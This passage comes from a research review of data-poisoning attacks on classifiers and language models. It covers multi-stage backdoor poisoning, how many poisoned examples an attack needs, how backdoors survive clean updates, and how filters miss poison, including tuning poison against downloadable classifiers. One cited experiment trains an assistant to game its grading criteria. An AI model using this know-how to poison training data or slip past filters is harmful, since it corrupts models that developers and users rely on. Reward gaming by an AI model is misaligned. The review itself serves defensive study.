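The attacks succeeded partly because the alarm threshold was too high. Halving it made several of them fail, and Kravchik and colleagues found that they could have cut it to a quarter of its original value without causing false alarms on the plant's data. They also ran two detectors side by side on artificial signals, one using 2 readings at a time and the other 22. The attack could still fool both, but it took 62 poisoned samples, compared with 8 or 5 for either one alone.

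On the artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept any false reading that its final layer could produce. The researchers doubted that this would work in a real plant, where natural changes would gradually undo the poisoning and an operator might notice something odd. Their simulation left out the effect of those natural changes, which corresponds to the pull in the accumulation formula.

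### A quiet build-up and a sudden collapse

The boiling frog attack gets slightly more effective each week, so a defender who happened to test the detector on floods could see the effect grow. Pang and colleagues designed their accumulative attack to have no visible effect until a single final update does the damage.

The drop from 82.09% to 27.66% mentioned earlier comes from the paper's simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in proposed changes to its weights. The model classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker tampered with the weight changes directly. Altering images alone would not have caused so large a drop.

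Attackers who could alter only the images did much less damage. In one of the strongest results of this kind, the final batch reduced accuracy from 81.16% to 70.13% after the build-up. Without the build-up, a final batch altered to the same degree reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 80.52%. In a related test, the final drop was about 12 points when the attacker altered every image in each batch, and about 6 points when it altered a tenth of them. Altering a tenth as many images therefore still did roughly half the damage, though a tenth is a large share of each batch.

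Longer preparation made the attack much more damaging. In another federated test, a clean final batch left accuracy at 84.12% after 50 steps of preparation and at 41.71% after 500. A defender could not have determined from the final batch how long the preparation had lasted.

Pang and colleagues tried three kinds of defense:

- **Watching accuracy.** The attacker got around this by stopping the build-up whenever accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80%.
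- **Anomaly detection.** Four standard methods rated the build-up images as less unusual than images from an ordinary poisoning attack.
- **Gradient clipping**, which caps the size of each change to the weights. A strict cap limited the final accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 to a few points in some settings. It did worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where accuracy still fell to 51.28% under the strictest cap. An ordinary poisoned batch under the same cap left it at 98.28%. Clipping also slowed down normal learning.

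A developer who tests every checkpoint before release would not ship a classifier that had just dropped to 28%, so the attack is a bigger threat to systems that go live after each update without a test. Even if a test catches the drop, going back to the previous checkpoint would restore a model that the attacker had already prepared, and training it on the same batch again would presumably cause the same collapse.

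### How much of this applies to language models

Filters that learn from their own decisions are a problem for any kind of model. If a developer trains a data filter on conversations that earlier versions of the filter accepted, a slow attacker can shift the filter as well as the model. The language model would be worse off than the Berkeley detector because it also keeps its weights from round to round, so poison that gets through once can keep affecting it until later training removes it.

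A fixed filter built from trusted data avoids the first problem, but it can't offer the guarantee that Wang and colleagues proved. Their proof depends on each example pushing the weights along its own input, which is true of logistic regression but not of a deep network. It also depends on the defender anticipating the attacker's target. With two classes, the defender can guess that the attacker wants to swap them, but a language model can go wrong in countless ways, and nobody knows in advance which one to block.

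Earlier attackers also had an easier job in some respects. They could raise traffic by exactly 5%, or move a water level by just less than would trigger the alarm, and in the later studies they could calculate the effect on the model beforehand. Text can't be adjusted so precisely, and a thumbs-up is either given or not. Keeping a sentence just below an alarm threshold is probably harder than keeping a number there, especially for an attacker without a copy of the model.

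On the other hand, text isn't constrained by physics the way a water plant's sensor readings are. A developer can check a false tank level against the flow meter, but has no measurement that would contradict one user's bad advice. Code is a partial exception because the developer can run it. If Kravchik and Shabtai were right that a small network has little room for hidden changes, a model with billions of weights has plenty, though their later results make that explanation less certain.

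The narrow goals of the older systems made failures easy to count. A flood either set off the alarm or didn't, so the researchers always knew how far their attack had progressed. A developer looking for a slight loss of honesty in a chatbot can't measure it unless someone has built a test for it.

The largest difference from language models is the attacker's share of the data. Depending on the study, the attacker supplied 10% of a stream, every reading from a sensor, or every image in a batch. An attacker who adds ten examples to a language model's update round of a million controls 0.001%. The gap may be much smaller for a rare subject. If only a hundred examples in that round concern the subject, the attacker's ten are 10% of them, the same share as in the 2019 experiments.

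## Do small amounts of poison add up in language models?

An attacker who controls 0.001% of each round's data needs the poison's effects to add up over many rounds. No published experiment seems to have tested whether they do in a language model by spreading a fixed amount of poison over many similar rounds. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that split poison between a few stages of training, or mixed it at a low concentration into a single training run.

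### Poison split between two stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues poisoned chat models at up to three stages of training.

First came supervised fine-tuning on prompts with good answers. Preference training followed, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the simpler of the two methods tested, works on a margin:

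m = log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))

P is the probability the model currently gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began. Training increases m, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. If an attacker swaps the two labels, training does the opposite.

The fine-tuning data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 dangerous requests with refusals. The attacker added a trigger, a short everyday phrase, to some of the dangerous requests and replaced their refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, the attacker swapped the labels of pairs that contained the same trigger. The researchers then gave the finished model 250 new dangerous requests and checked by hand how often it complied.

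These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of the four models. The fine-tuning percentages are shares of the 4,500 refusals only, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. The DPO percentages are shares of a public Anthropic dataset of preference pairs, and the paper doesn't include the number of pairs used.

| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
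| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget of 1.5% does better by splitting it than by using it all on DPO. The evidence is fairly weak. The percentages refer to different datasets, so the two attacks didn't use the same number of poisoned examples. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of the 250 requests, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the result varies by chance.

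The results show more clearly that the fine-tuning poison still mattered after it seemed to be gone. Clean DPO reduced the attack success rate to 0%, even with 4% of the fine-tuning refusals poisoned. But with about 22 poisoned refusals in the fine-tuning data, poisoning 1% of the DPO pairs was enough for complete success, whereas the attack needed 2% without them. The stage at which the poison was added also mattered. The attack with 2% in fine-tuning and 0.5% in DPO had the larger nominal budget but did much worse, presumably because it left too little poison for the final stage.

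### Reward models, and a clean stage in between

The other form of preference training is RLHF with a separate reward model. The developer first trains the reward model to predict which answers people prefer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

PPO was harder to attack than DPO, where poisoning the preference data was enough by itself. With PPO, as in the earlier example, poisoned refusals and poisoned preference data worked only together. This combined attack succeeded on the larger models but failed on Qwen3 1.7B, even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the pairs. PPO attacks probably need both kinds of poison because PPO can reinforce only answers that the language model produces. A poisoned reward model has nothing harmful to reward unless the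 fine-tuning poison makes the language model sometimes produce harmful answers.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran all three stages in a row on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, always poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs. Clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning, and the poisoned reward model didn't restore it. Poison in the DPO stage lasted into PPO. A slow attacker who contributes to every round would therefore try to avoid leaving a clean stage between poisoned ones.

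Two attackers with different triggers barely helped each other. The researchers tested this on Llama-3 8B by poisoning 1% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data with one trigger and 1% of the DPO pairs with another, then scoring the answers with a clean reward model. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers had about the same effect as the DPO trigger alone. In the PPO version, neither trigger changed the scores much. If this holds over many rounds, unrelated attackers won't necessarily strengthen each other's attacks, and a single attacker will have to keep using the same trigger or pursuing the same goal. That consistency might help a defender who compares rounds.

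Two or three different stages are still a poor approximation of dozens of similar rounds. Fine-tuning and preference training train the model differently, and the interaction with PPO may depend on that difference. The doses were also large. Even 0.5% is 500 times the share of poison in a round of a million examples to which an attacker has added ten. The paper mentions in a footnote that real training may involve more than three stages, but it doesn't test this.

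The percentages don't transfer well to other attacks either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a DPO attack that used a topic as the trigger and aimed to make the model express a negative view of AI. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% of the time on a Qwen model.

Poison can also survive clean training that might be expected to remove it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset and kept all later training data clean. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command. In a model with 4 billion weights, it worked on 92.0% of triggered prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This measure favours the attacker because it counts a prompt as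 a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With a rarer trigger, the success rate after reinforcement learning was only 10.5%.

The difference may again depend on whether the clean data contradicts the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference pairs came from a dataset about harmless behavior, while the later training in Hu and colleagues' experiment probably contained little that contradicted their backdoor.

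### The near-constant count

Adding more clean data may not help much if it doesn't contradict the poison. This is the most natural reading of Souly and colleagues' result with 250 malicious documents.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and placed the poison at random points in the data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. The largest model's data had about one poisoned document per billion tokens, which is sparser than ten examples in a million.

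Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more harmful backdoor, one that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate, S, where k is the number of poisoned examples and n is the total number of examples:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

The quantity 0.86^k shrinks by 14% with each additional poisoned example, so n soon has little effect. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so it would be unwise to rely on this one for datasets of many millions of examples.

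Several of their other findings bear on slow attacks:

- Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through fine-tuning.
- In further pretraining of a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, where the backdoor switched the output from English to German, packing more poison into each batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.
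- The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, made a large difference. To exceed 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

The first two findings favor an attacker who spreads the poison thinly. The last suggests that an attacker would need more poison if the developer updated the model gently.

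The count isn't constant under all conditions, however. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained models to answer "Michael" in German, and diluting the poison sometimes made it more effective. Gemma-3-4b-it, for example, didn't learn the behavior at all from 15,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones. But too much dilution could make the attack fail. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the behavior from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400.

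The amount of poison in each batch seems to matter. With 500 poisoned examples, the behavior weakened as more clean data reduced the average to less than one poisoned example per batch. With 1,500, the peak rate of German answers stayed between 42% and 62% with up to 400,000 clean examples, even though the average batch at 400,000 contained only 0.48 poisoned examples. An attacker who adds five examples to a round of a million would average less than one-thousandth of an example in a batch of 128. *Homeopathic Learning* includes no test close to that dilution. Souly and colleagues' largest model learned from extremely diluted poison, but its backdoor only produced gibberish.

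Clean training after the last dose can also weaken a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Llama, a further 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. The Pythia backdoor faded much more slowly. Training on examples that directly contradicted the backdoor worked far faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly reduced the German backdoor's success rate, and with 100 or more the rate was below 30%.

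### Falsehoods against facts

A false belief differs from a backdoor because the clean data may contain the correct answer. *Layer of Truth* tests this conflict in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. The researchers wrote true and false versions of 52 facts in many styles, including news reports and forum posts, and continued pretraining the models on only these texts. The poison ratio is therefore the share of statements about the tested facts that are false, so a ratio of 10% means nine true statements for every false one.

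| False statements in the training data | Answers that repeat the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

(The abstract gives a figure of over 55% for the 50% ratio as well, which conflicts with the detailed results.)

The share of poison mattered a great deal here because each true statement counteracted a false one. An attacker could most easily reach a high ratio of false to true statements on a rare subject, but the experiment didn't test this. It used well-established facts, and some concrete, common ones were easier to change than specialized ones.

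A routine release test might miss this kind of damage. In the 7-billion-weight model, scores on an alignment test and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, stayed mostly stable, but scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. Models at early checkpoints also invented coherent explanations for their false answers. Later, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into repetition.

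*Layer of Truth* studies continual pretraining, but it trained each model in one continuous run of 12,000 steps at a constant poison ratio, rather than in separate update rounds. The saved checkpoints track how beliefs changed under steady exposure, so they can't show what happens when a few falsehoods arrive in each of many updates, surrounded by unrelated text.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) covers much smaller doses. The researchers simulated an attacker who posts comments in public discussions that a crawler later collects, and measured how often the trained model preferred what the comments promoted. In a small model with 65 million weights, that preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the training text, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%.

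So a hundred times as much poison had only about six times the effect, and the first small dose did far more for its size than later ones. This helps an attacker who controls a tiny share of the data and only wants to tilt the model's opinions, since there was no sign of a threshold like the one for backdoors. However, ordinary fine-tuning removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, as their backdoor worked on 13.1% of triggered prompts in their smallest model and 92.7% in their largest. It's therefore too early to say whether larger models are generally easier or harder to poison.

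### Votes from ordinary users

In these experiments, the attacker wrote the poisoned text. A chatbot user can usually only write prompts and rate the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* describes an attack that uses only prompts and ratings. The attacker writes prompts that make the model produce a false statement some of the time, then upvotes the answers that contain it.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta and 2,000 feedback examples, of which 200 were malicious. Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's type of prompt. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. It was still 73% when 100 malicious examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that most ordinary feedback is about other subjects and so does not counteract the attack.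 This fits the pattern in Souly and colleagues' results.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It then mostly went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. The effect also depended on the training method. Most experiments used a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, the reported effect was only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. The paper calls these results comparable, which seems too generous.

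Insecure code was the exception. With 200 malicious examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of open-ended programming answers. It could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so the votes only had to change which one it wrote more often. A slow attacker would probably also find it easier to shift a model between behaviors it already has than to teach it a new one.

Honest users might reinforce such an attack. Insecure code usually runs, so a programmer in a hurry may accept it. In a system like Cursor's, which treats acceptance as a reward, each such acceptance would strengthen the attack. No experiment has tested this. Sanderson and colleagues left out one common type of reinforcement learning because its rewards come from fixed rules, so an attacker has no human ratings to poison. Systems that get their rewards from users don't have that protection.

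*LLM Hypnosis* covers a single batch of feedback and one round of training. Over many rounds, the attacker would vote on answers from a model that earlier votes had already changed. That could make the attack easier, because the false answer would appear more often and the attacker could see what was working. One person could easily cast two hundred votes over a few months. But the experiments used at most a hundred ordinary examples for each malicious one, and a popular product would dilute the votes far more.

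### From one training run to many rounds

Other recent papers come close to the missing experiment. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests the reverse design, with one poisoned stage followed by clean ones. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who can poison many tasks in a row, but its analysis is mathematical. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), poisoned feedback changes an agent's written instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. A 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues listed gradual injection over several learning cycles as a topic for future research, and it still seems to be an open topic.

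Without that experiment, we can only reason about whether a count from one training run should carry over, and there is a good argument that it should. A training run is already a long series of small updates, and most of the updates in Souly and colleagues' largest run must have contained no poison. If a developer cut such a run into 50 pieces and released a checkpoint after each one, but changed nothing else about the training, the final weights would be the same, and so would the backdoor.

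In practice, whether the poison adds up depends heavily on where each round of training starts. If the developer returns to the original model every time and trains it only on the newest data, the poison from earlier rounds is gone. If the developer instead trains the original model on all the data collected so far, the poison accumulates in the dataset, and the count from a single run should apply fairly well. The outcome is uncertain for a model like Composer, where each round continues from the latest checkpoint and uses new data.

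The learning rate may also fall toward the end of each round. When Souly and colleagues lowered it steadily during fine-tuning, poison at the end had little effect. If an attacker can't control the order of the data, some of the poison in every round would then come too late to have much effect. And if the developer repeats safety training in each round, the model regularly trains on examples that contradict a backdoor that suppresses refusals, but perhaps on none that contradict a preference for insecure code.

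A long history of clean training might offer some protection, but the evidence is mixed. Attacking Llama at the end of fine-tuning took more poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. But Pythia learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, whether it had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

The available results are mixed on whether an attacker could succeed by adding five examples to each round of a million. Llama's backdoor had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples, a tenth of one round, so the effect of each dose might wear off long before the next arrived. But the largest pretrained model learned its backdoor when poison made up about one part in 600,000 of its data, and the attacker's five examples would be a larger share, one part in 200,000.

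## Do later benign updates remove the poison?

An attacker who adds five poisoned examples to each round of training needs most of their effect to last until the next round. Training on new data tends to overwrite what a model learned before, including poison. But it also overwrites skills that developers want to keep, and the methods they use to prevent that loss can preserve the poison too.

### Why networks forget, and how developers prevent it

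Catastrophic forgetting happens because training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the current data. This can change weights that an older skill depends on, so the skill can fade or disappear. Researchers usually study forgetting by training a network on a sequence of tasks, such as telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, then 2 and 3. Each task stands in for an update round, although successive rounds of chatbot data are far more alike than these tasks are.

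Backdoors fade in the same way. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three standard image backdoors in the first of five tasks. In one example, a trigger made the network mistake a dog for a cat. All three backdoors stopped working on that picture within three new tasks. But under one learning method, the backdoors still worked an average of 73% to 75% of the time across the whole sequence, although their success rate fell as it went on.

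There are two main ways to reduce forgetting. One is to penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, write the quantity that training then minimizes as:

loss on new data + λ × Σ I(i) × (θ(i) − θ\*(i))²

Here θ(i) is weight number i, θ\*(i) is its value after the earlier tasks, and I(i) measures how much that weight mattered for those tasks. A larger λ preserves more old knowledge but makes it harder to learn anything new.

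The other remedy is replay, which mixes old examples, or imitations from a generative model, into the new data. In a common version, the new data in task t has a weight of 1/t, so by the tenth task it counts for a tenth of the training objective.

Neither the weight penalty nor replay separates useful skills from backdoors. The penalty protects every weight that mattered in earlier training, including any that a backdoor relies on. With replay, a developer who has unknowingly stored poisoned examples will train the model on them again in every round, without any further effort from the attacker.

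### Clean replay can preserve a backdoor too

Replay can help an attacker even if all the stored examples are clean. The evidence comes from experiments in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, but the trigger made them answer "sorry, I cannot answer that." The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and later on code and math problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

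| Model | Backdoor | Success at release | After clean reviews | After code and math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ordinary | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Optimized | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Optimized | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the optimized backdoor, the researchers searched for a trigger that the model would learn through changes similar to those it makes when learning to classify reviews. Training on clean reviews then reinforced the backdoor instead of erasing it.

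Replaying the reviews in the last stage helped preserve the backdoor. Without replay, the optimized backdoor's success rate in Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 100% to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing some of the weights also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but the model then solved only 10% of the coding problems, compared with 46% after ordinary training.

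This attacker trained the whole model before releasing it, so a user who can only submit feedback would find the attack much harder to copy. Such a user might find a trigger using a similar open model, but the paper didn't test whether a trigger found on one model works on another. It also covered only two clean stages.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor in another way, by showing the model what the trigger is for. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade its work, always under the same unusual system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as before this training. When clean answers under a normal prompt made up 80% of the training examples, the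 rate rose to 15.7% under the unusual prompt but didn't rise under the normal one.

The paper's explanation is that if every example contains the trigger, the model has no evidence that the trigger makes a difference. Clean examples of the same kind provide that evidence, but unrelated instruction data didn't produce the effect by itself. The experiments mixed clean and poisoned data in one training set, so they don't show whether clean rounds after a poisoned one would have the same effect. However, a developer who replays stored poisoned data alongside new clean examples of the same kind would recreate that mixture.

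### Backdoors built to last

Guo and colleagues also designed two backdoors to survive continual learning, both of which need more access than a data supplier has. In the "blind" attack, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the training loss, perhaps by planting the altered code in a public library, and the developer uses that code for every task. In the "latent" attack, the attacker controls the training for a single task, and the training before and after it is clean.

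The researchers tested the latent attack on six learning methods, four that limit changes to what the network has learned and two that use replay. They put the trigger in 5% of the first task's images and then trained the network on four or nine more tasks. Success rates ranged from 82% to 95% across all combinations of method, network and dataset. The blind attack did about as well.

The latent backdoor lasted because the attack placed it in neurons that were important for the first task, which later training tended to change less. In one test, the weights of such neurons moved by 0.05 on average over four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. When the researchers put the backdoor in random neurons, it began to fail at the second task. An attacker who can only add text to a dataset has no direct way to choose which neurons hold the backdoor.

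In one test on text, a network built on the language model BERT sorted newsgroup posts by subject over ten tasks, and a backdoor made it label hockey posts as baseball when they contained the name of a baseball player. The backdoor worked 93.4% of the time on average, with a low of 85% in the last task. The learning method in this test activates a different set of neurons for each task, which presumably helped protect the backdoor from later training.

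Even these backdoors weakened a little. In tests that started the attack at different points in the sequence, the average drop in success rate was up to about 2 percentage points per task. That hardly matters over five or ten tasks, but at one point per task, a backdoor that starts with a 90% success rate would fall to 50% after 40 tasks, though nobody has tested that many.

Two defenses barely reduced the attack's success rate, which fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU. SentiNet looks for a small region of an image that determines the network's answer. I-BAU searches for small changes that cause errors and retrains the network to resist them. However, Guo and colleagues had adjusted the attack to evade each defense, which requires control of the training.

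### Damage that clean rounds don't repair

Poison without a trigger can also have lasting effects. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) split ten image classes into five tasks of two classes each. Their attacker knew nothing about the model or the other tasks, and blurred every image of one class in the third task.

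By the end of training, accuracy on the two earlier tasks was 43.8%, compared with 62.3% without the attack. Accuracy on the two later tasks was 50.2% instead of 63.9%, even though their data was clean. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to rely on blur to separate the classes, and that this made it worse at learning real differences afterwards. When a network trained on all five tasks at once, the same blurred images did almost no harm outside their own task.

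When Pawlak and colleagues raised the strength of the penalty on forgetting from 1 to 10, the accuracy lost to the attack more than doubled on earlier tasks and fell by about 40% on later ones. Replaying stored images worked much better. With 2,000 clean images stored, only the poisoned task lost accuracy. But Pawlak and colleagues call it unrealistic to guarantee that the stored images are clean, and a slow attacker who contributes to every round would probably get some poison into storage.

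The dose was very large for a single round. Blurring 80% of the images in the affected classes did much less harm than blurring all of them, so these results don't show that a few examples per round could do similar damage.

Pawlak and colleagues also built a detector that runs after each task. It compares the network's internal responses to the task's data before and after training, and adds up the differences from layer to layer. If the total grows more steeply than it did for a clean task early in the sequence, the developer discards the update and returns to the previous checkpoint. (The paper introduces this as a comparison of weights, but the algorithm compares responses.)

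The detector caught 80% of attacks that altered every class in a task and 60% of those that altered half the classes. It also flagged about 2% of clean tasks, which at Cursor's fastest pace would mean discarding nearly 40 good updates a year. Attacks with less poison were harder to catch, so a handful of poisoned examples in a million would presumably go undetected.

An attacker can also use later rounds to remove a behavior. Liu and Ditzler's 2023 attack aimed to make a network forget its first task by poisoning the fourth and fifth. With a generative form of replay, poisoning 1% of the data in those two tasks reduced accuracy on the first from 87% to about 72% on one digit dataset, even when the attacker didn't know the network's design. Accuracy on the poisoned tasks hardly changed. In a separate test on rotated digits, each of four outlier filters found at most about a fifth of the poison.

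### Poison from pretraining

Chatbots already go through one long sequence of updates, since fine-tuning follows pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data, first to fine-tune the models on helpful and harmless answers and then for DPO.

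They tried four goals, and three of them had measurable effects on the finished chatbots:

- **Gibberish.** The trigger made some models produce nonsense on up to 100% of prompts.
- **Leaking the prompt.** With the trigger, all but the smallest model revealed more of their confidential instructions than a handwritten attack could extract from clean models.
- **False beliefs and preferences.** Models favored the attacker's chosen product or false fact more often than clean models did. This needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the subject.
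- **Answering dangerous requests.** The trigger produced no measurable increase in unsafe answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models in the last result had never reliably learned the behavior, even before safety training, because they couldn't yet give coherent answers to dangerous requests. The models had trained on only about 5% of a full pretraining dataset. Souly and colleagues cite the result as evidence that such backdoors mostly don't persist. But a more capable model might learn the backdoor, and this experiment doesn't show whether safety training would then remove it.

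The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. However, it is a very simple behavior, and the poison arrived in one long training run instead of separate rounds.

### How much topping up an attack needs

Training that directly contradicted the German backdoor weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo and had a stronger effect in Pythia. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, training on 2,000 German questions with English answers brought Pythia's attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

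Clean training may also make a backdoor harder to find before removing it. Right after poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly stopped these mistakes, which would leave a tester with fewer accidental clues, but the real trigger kept working much of the time.

The faster the poison decays, the more the attacker must keep adding. Suppose a backdoor needs the combined effect of 250 poisoned examples, and benign training undoes a fraction r of the accumulated effect each round. By the accumulation formula, five new examples per round can never add up to more than 5/r, so the attack succeeds only if r is below 2%. If r is 10%, the attacker needs 25 new examples per round to stay at 250. If the poison decayed as fast as the Llama backdoor did, the attacker would have to plant nearly the whole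 backdoor again each round.

But r may not be constant. When Souly and colleagues poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and then continued training on clean data, the attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically over about a thousand batches. In a logarithmic decline, each tenfold increase in clean training lowers the success rate by about the same amount, so the poison's effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

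The shape of the decline could make a large difference to a slow attack. Suppose a dose has lost a third of its effect by the time it is ten rounds old. If r is constant, repeated doses build up to about 23 times the effect of one. If the decline is logarithmic, the dose loses another third by round 100 and the rest by round 1,000, and repeated doses build up to about 144 times the effect of one. A developer who measured the decay for only ten rounds could easily mistake one pattern for the other. The logarithmic pattern comes from a single backdoor that was already fully working, so small doses may behave differently. No published measurements seem to follow a backdoor in a language model through more than a few rounds of benign updates.

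If the poison fades, the attacker has to keep accounts or websites running and keep sending poison for the whole attack, which gives the developer's filters a new chance to catch it in every round. If the poison lasts, the attacker can stop once the backdoor works. Inspecting new data after that won't reveal the attack, because all of it is clean.

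## Can a filter that reads one example at a time find the harmful ones?

If the poison's effect fades, an attacker has to get new examples past the developer's filters in every round. How hard that is depends mostly on whether each example looks harmful by itself.

### What the filters look for

A toxicity classifier is a model that recognizes harmful text. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, reads a question with its answer and estimates the probability that they are unsafe. Developers often reduce this probability to a yes-or-no label, which loses information. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the probabilities behind WildGuard's labels, from a similar classifier, contained a lot of information about which examples were unsafe.

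A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions about what to look for, so the developer can adapt it to a new threat by rewriting the instructions.

Outlier detection removes examples that stand out from the rest of the round or from a trusted dataset, perhaps because they contain unusual words, so it doesn't need a definition of harm.

### Openly harmful text is the easy case

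Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, mixed 100 openly harmful questions and answers with 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 4% to 98%. When Llama Guard filtered the data first, the rate rose only to 7%. When OpenAI's moderation tool filtered it instead, the rate rose to 75%.

Simple methods can also catch a conspicuous backdoor. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge on a dataset with an odd trigger word, and each caught every example that contained the word.

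Filters like these could catch much of the poison used in the experiments on language models. Souly and colleagues' documents contained gibberish, and Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning poison paired dangerous requests with harmful answers.

### Twenty poisoned examples in 100,000

Even a good filter lets some poisoned examples through. Suppose each round has 100,000 examples, 20 of them poisoned, and the filter catches 95% of the poisoned examples and flags 1% of the benign ones.

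| | Poisoned | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 99,980 |
| Flagged | 19 | about 1,000 |
| Passed | 1 | about 98,980 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged examples are poisoned. At a minute each, a reviewer would need 17 hours to check them all, more than three times the length of Cursor's shortest cycle. The developer could instead discard all of them and lose only 1% of the benign data, but wouldn't learn that an attack was under way. Counting the flags in one round wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the number of benign flags would typically vary by about 30 through chance.

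The filter does slow the attacker down. If the attack needs 250 examples, it takes 250 rounds instead of 13. At Cursor's fastest pace, that is 52 days instead of less than three, and for a model with a new release every three months, it is more than 60 years. Sending more poison would be risky. To get 20 examples through each round, the attacker would have to submit 400, and the 380 that the filter caught would raise the number of flags from about 1,000 to about 1,380, an increase a developer would almost certainly notice.

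If the poison's effect fades between rounds, the filter may stop the attack altogether. By the accumulation formula, the attack could succeed with the filter in place only if benign training undid less than 0.4% of that effect each round, compared with less than 8% without the filter.

These figures assume that every poisoned example has the same independent 5% chance of passing, but a filter may repeatedly miss one kind of text. An attacker who found a kind that passed half the time would need 25 rounds, and one who found a kind that always passed would be back to 13. Attackers can search for such text in private with Llama Guard, which anyone can download. They learn much less when a developer keeps the filter secret and doesn't reveal which examples it drops.

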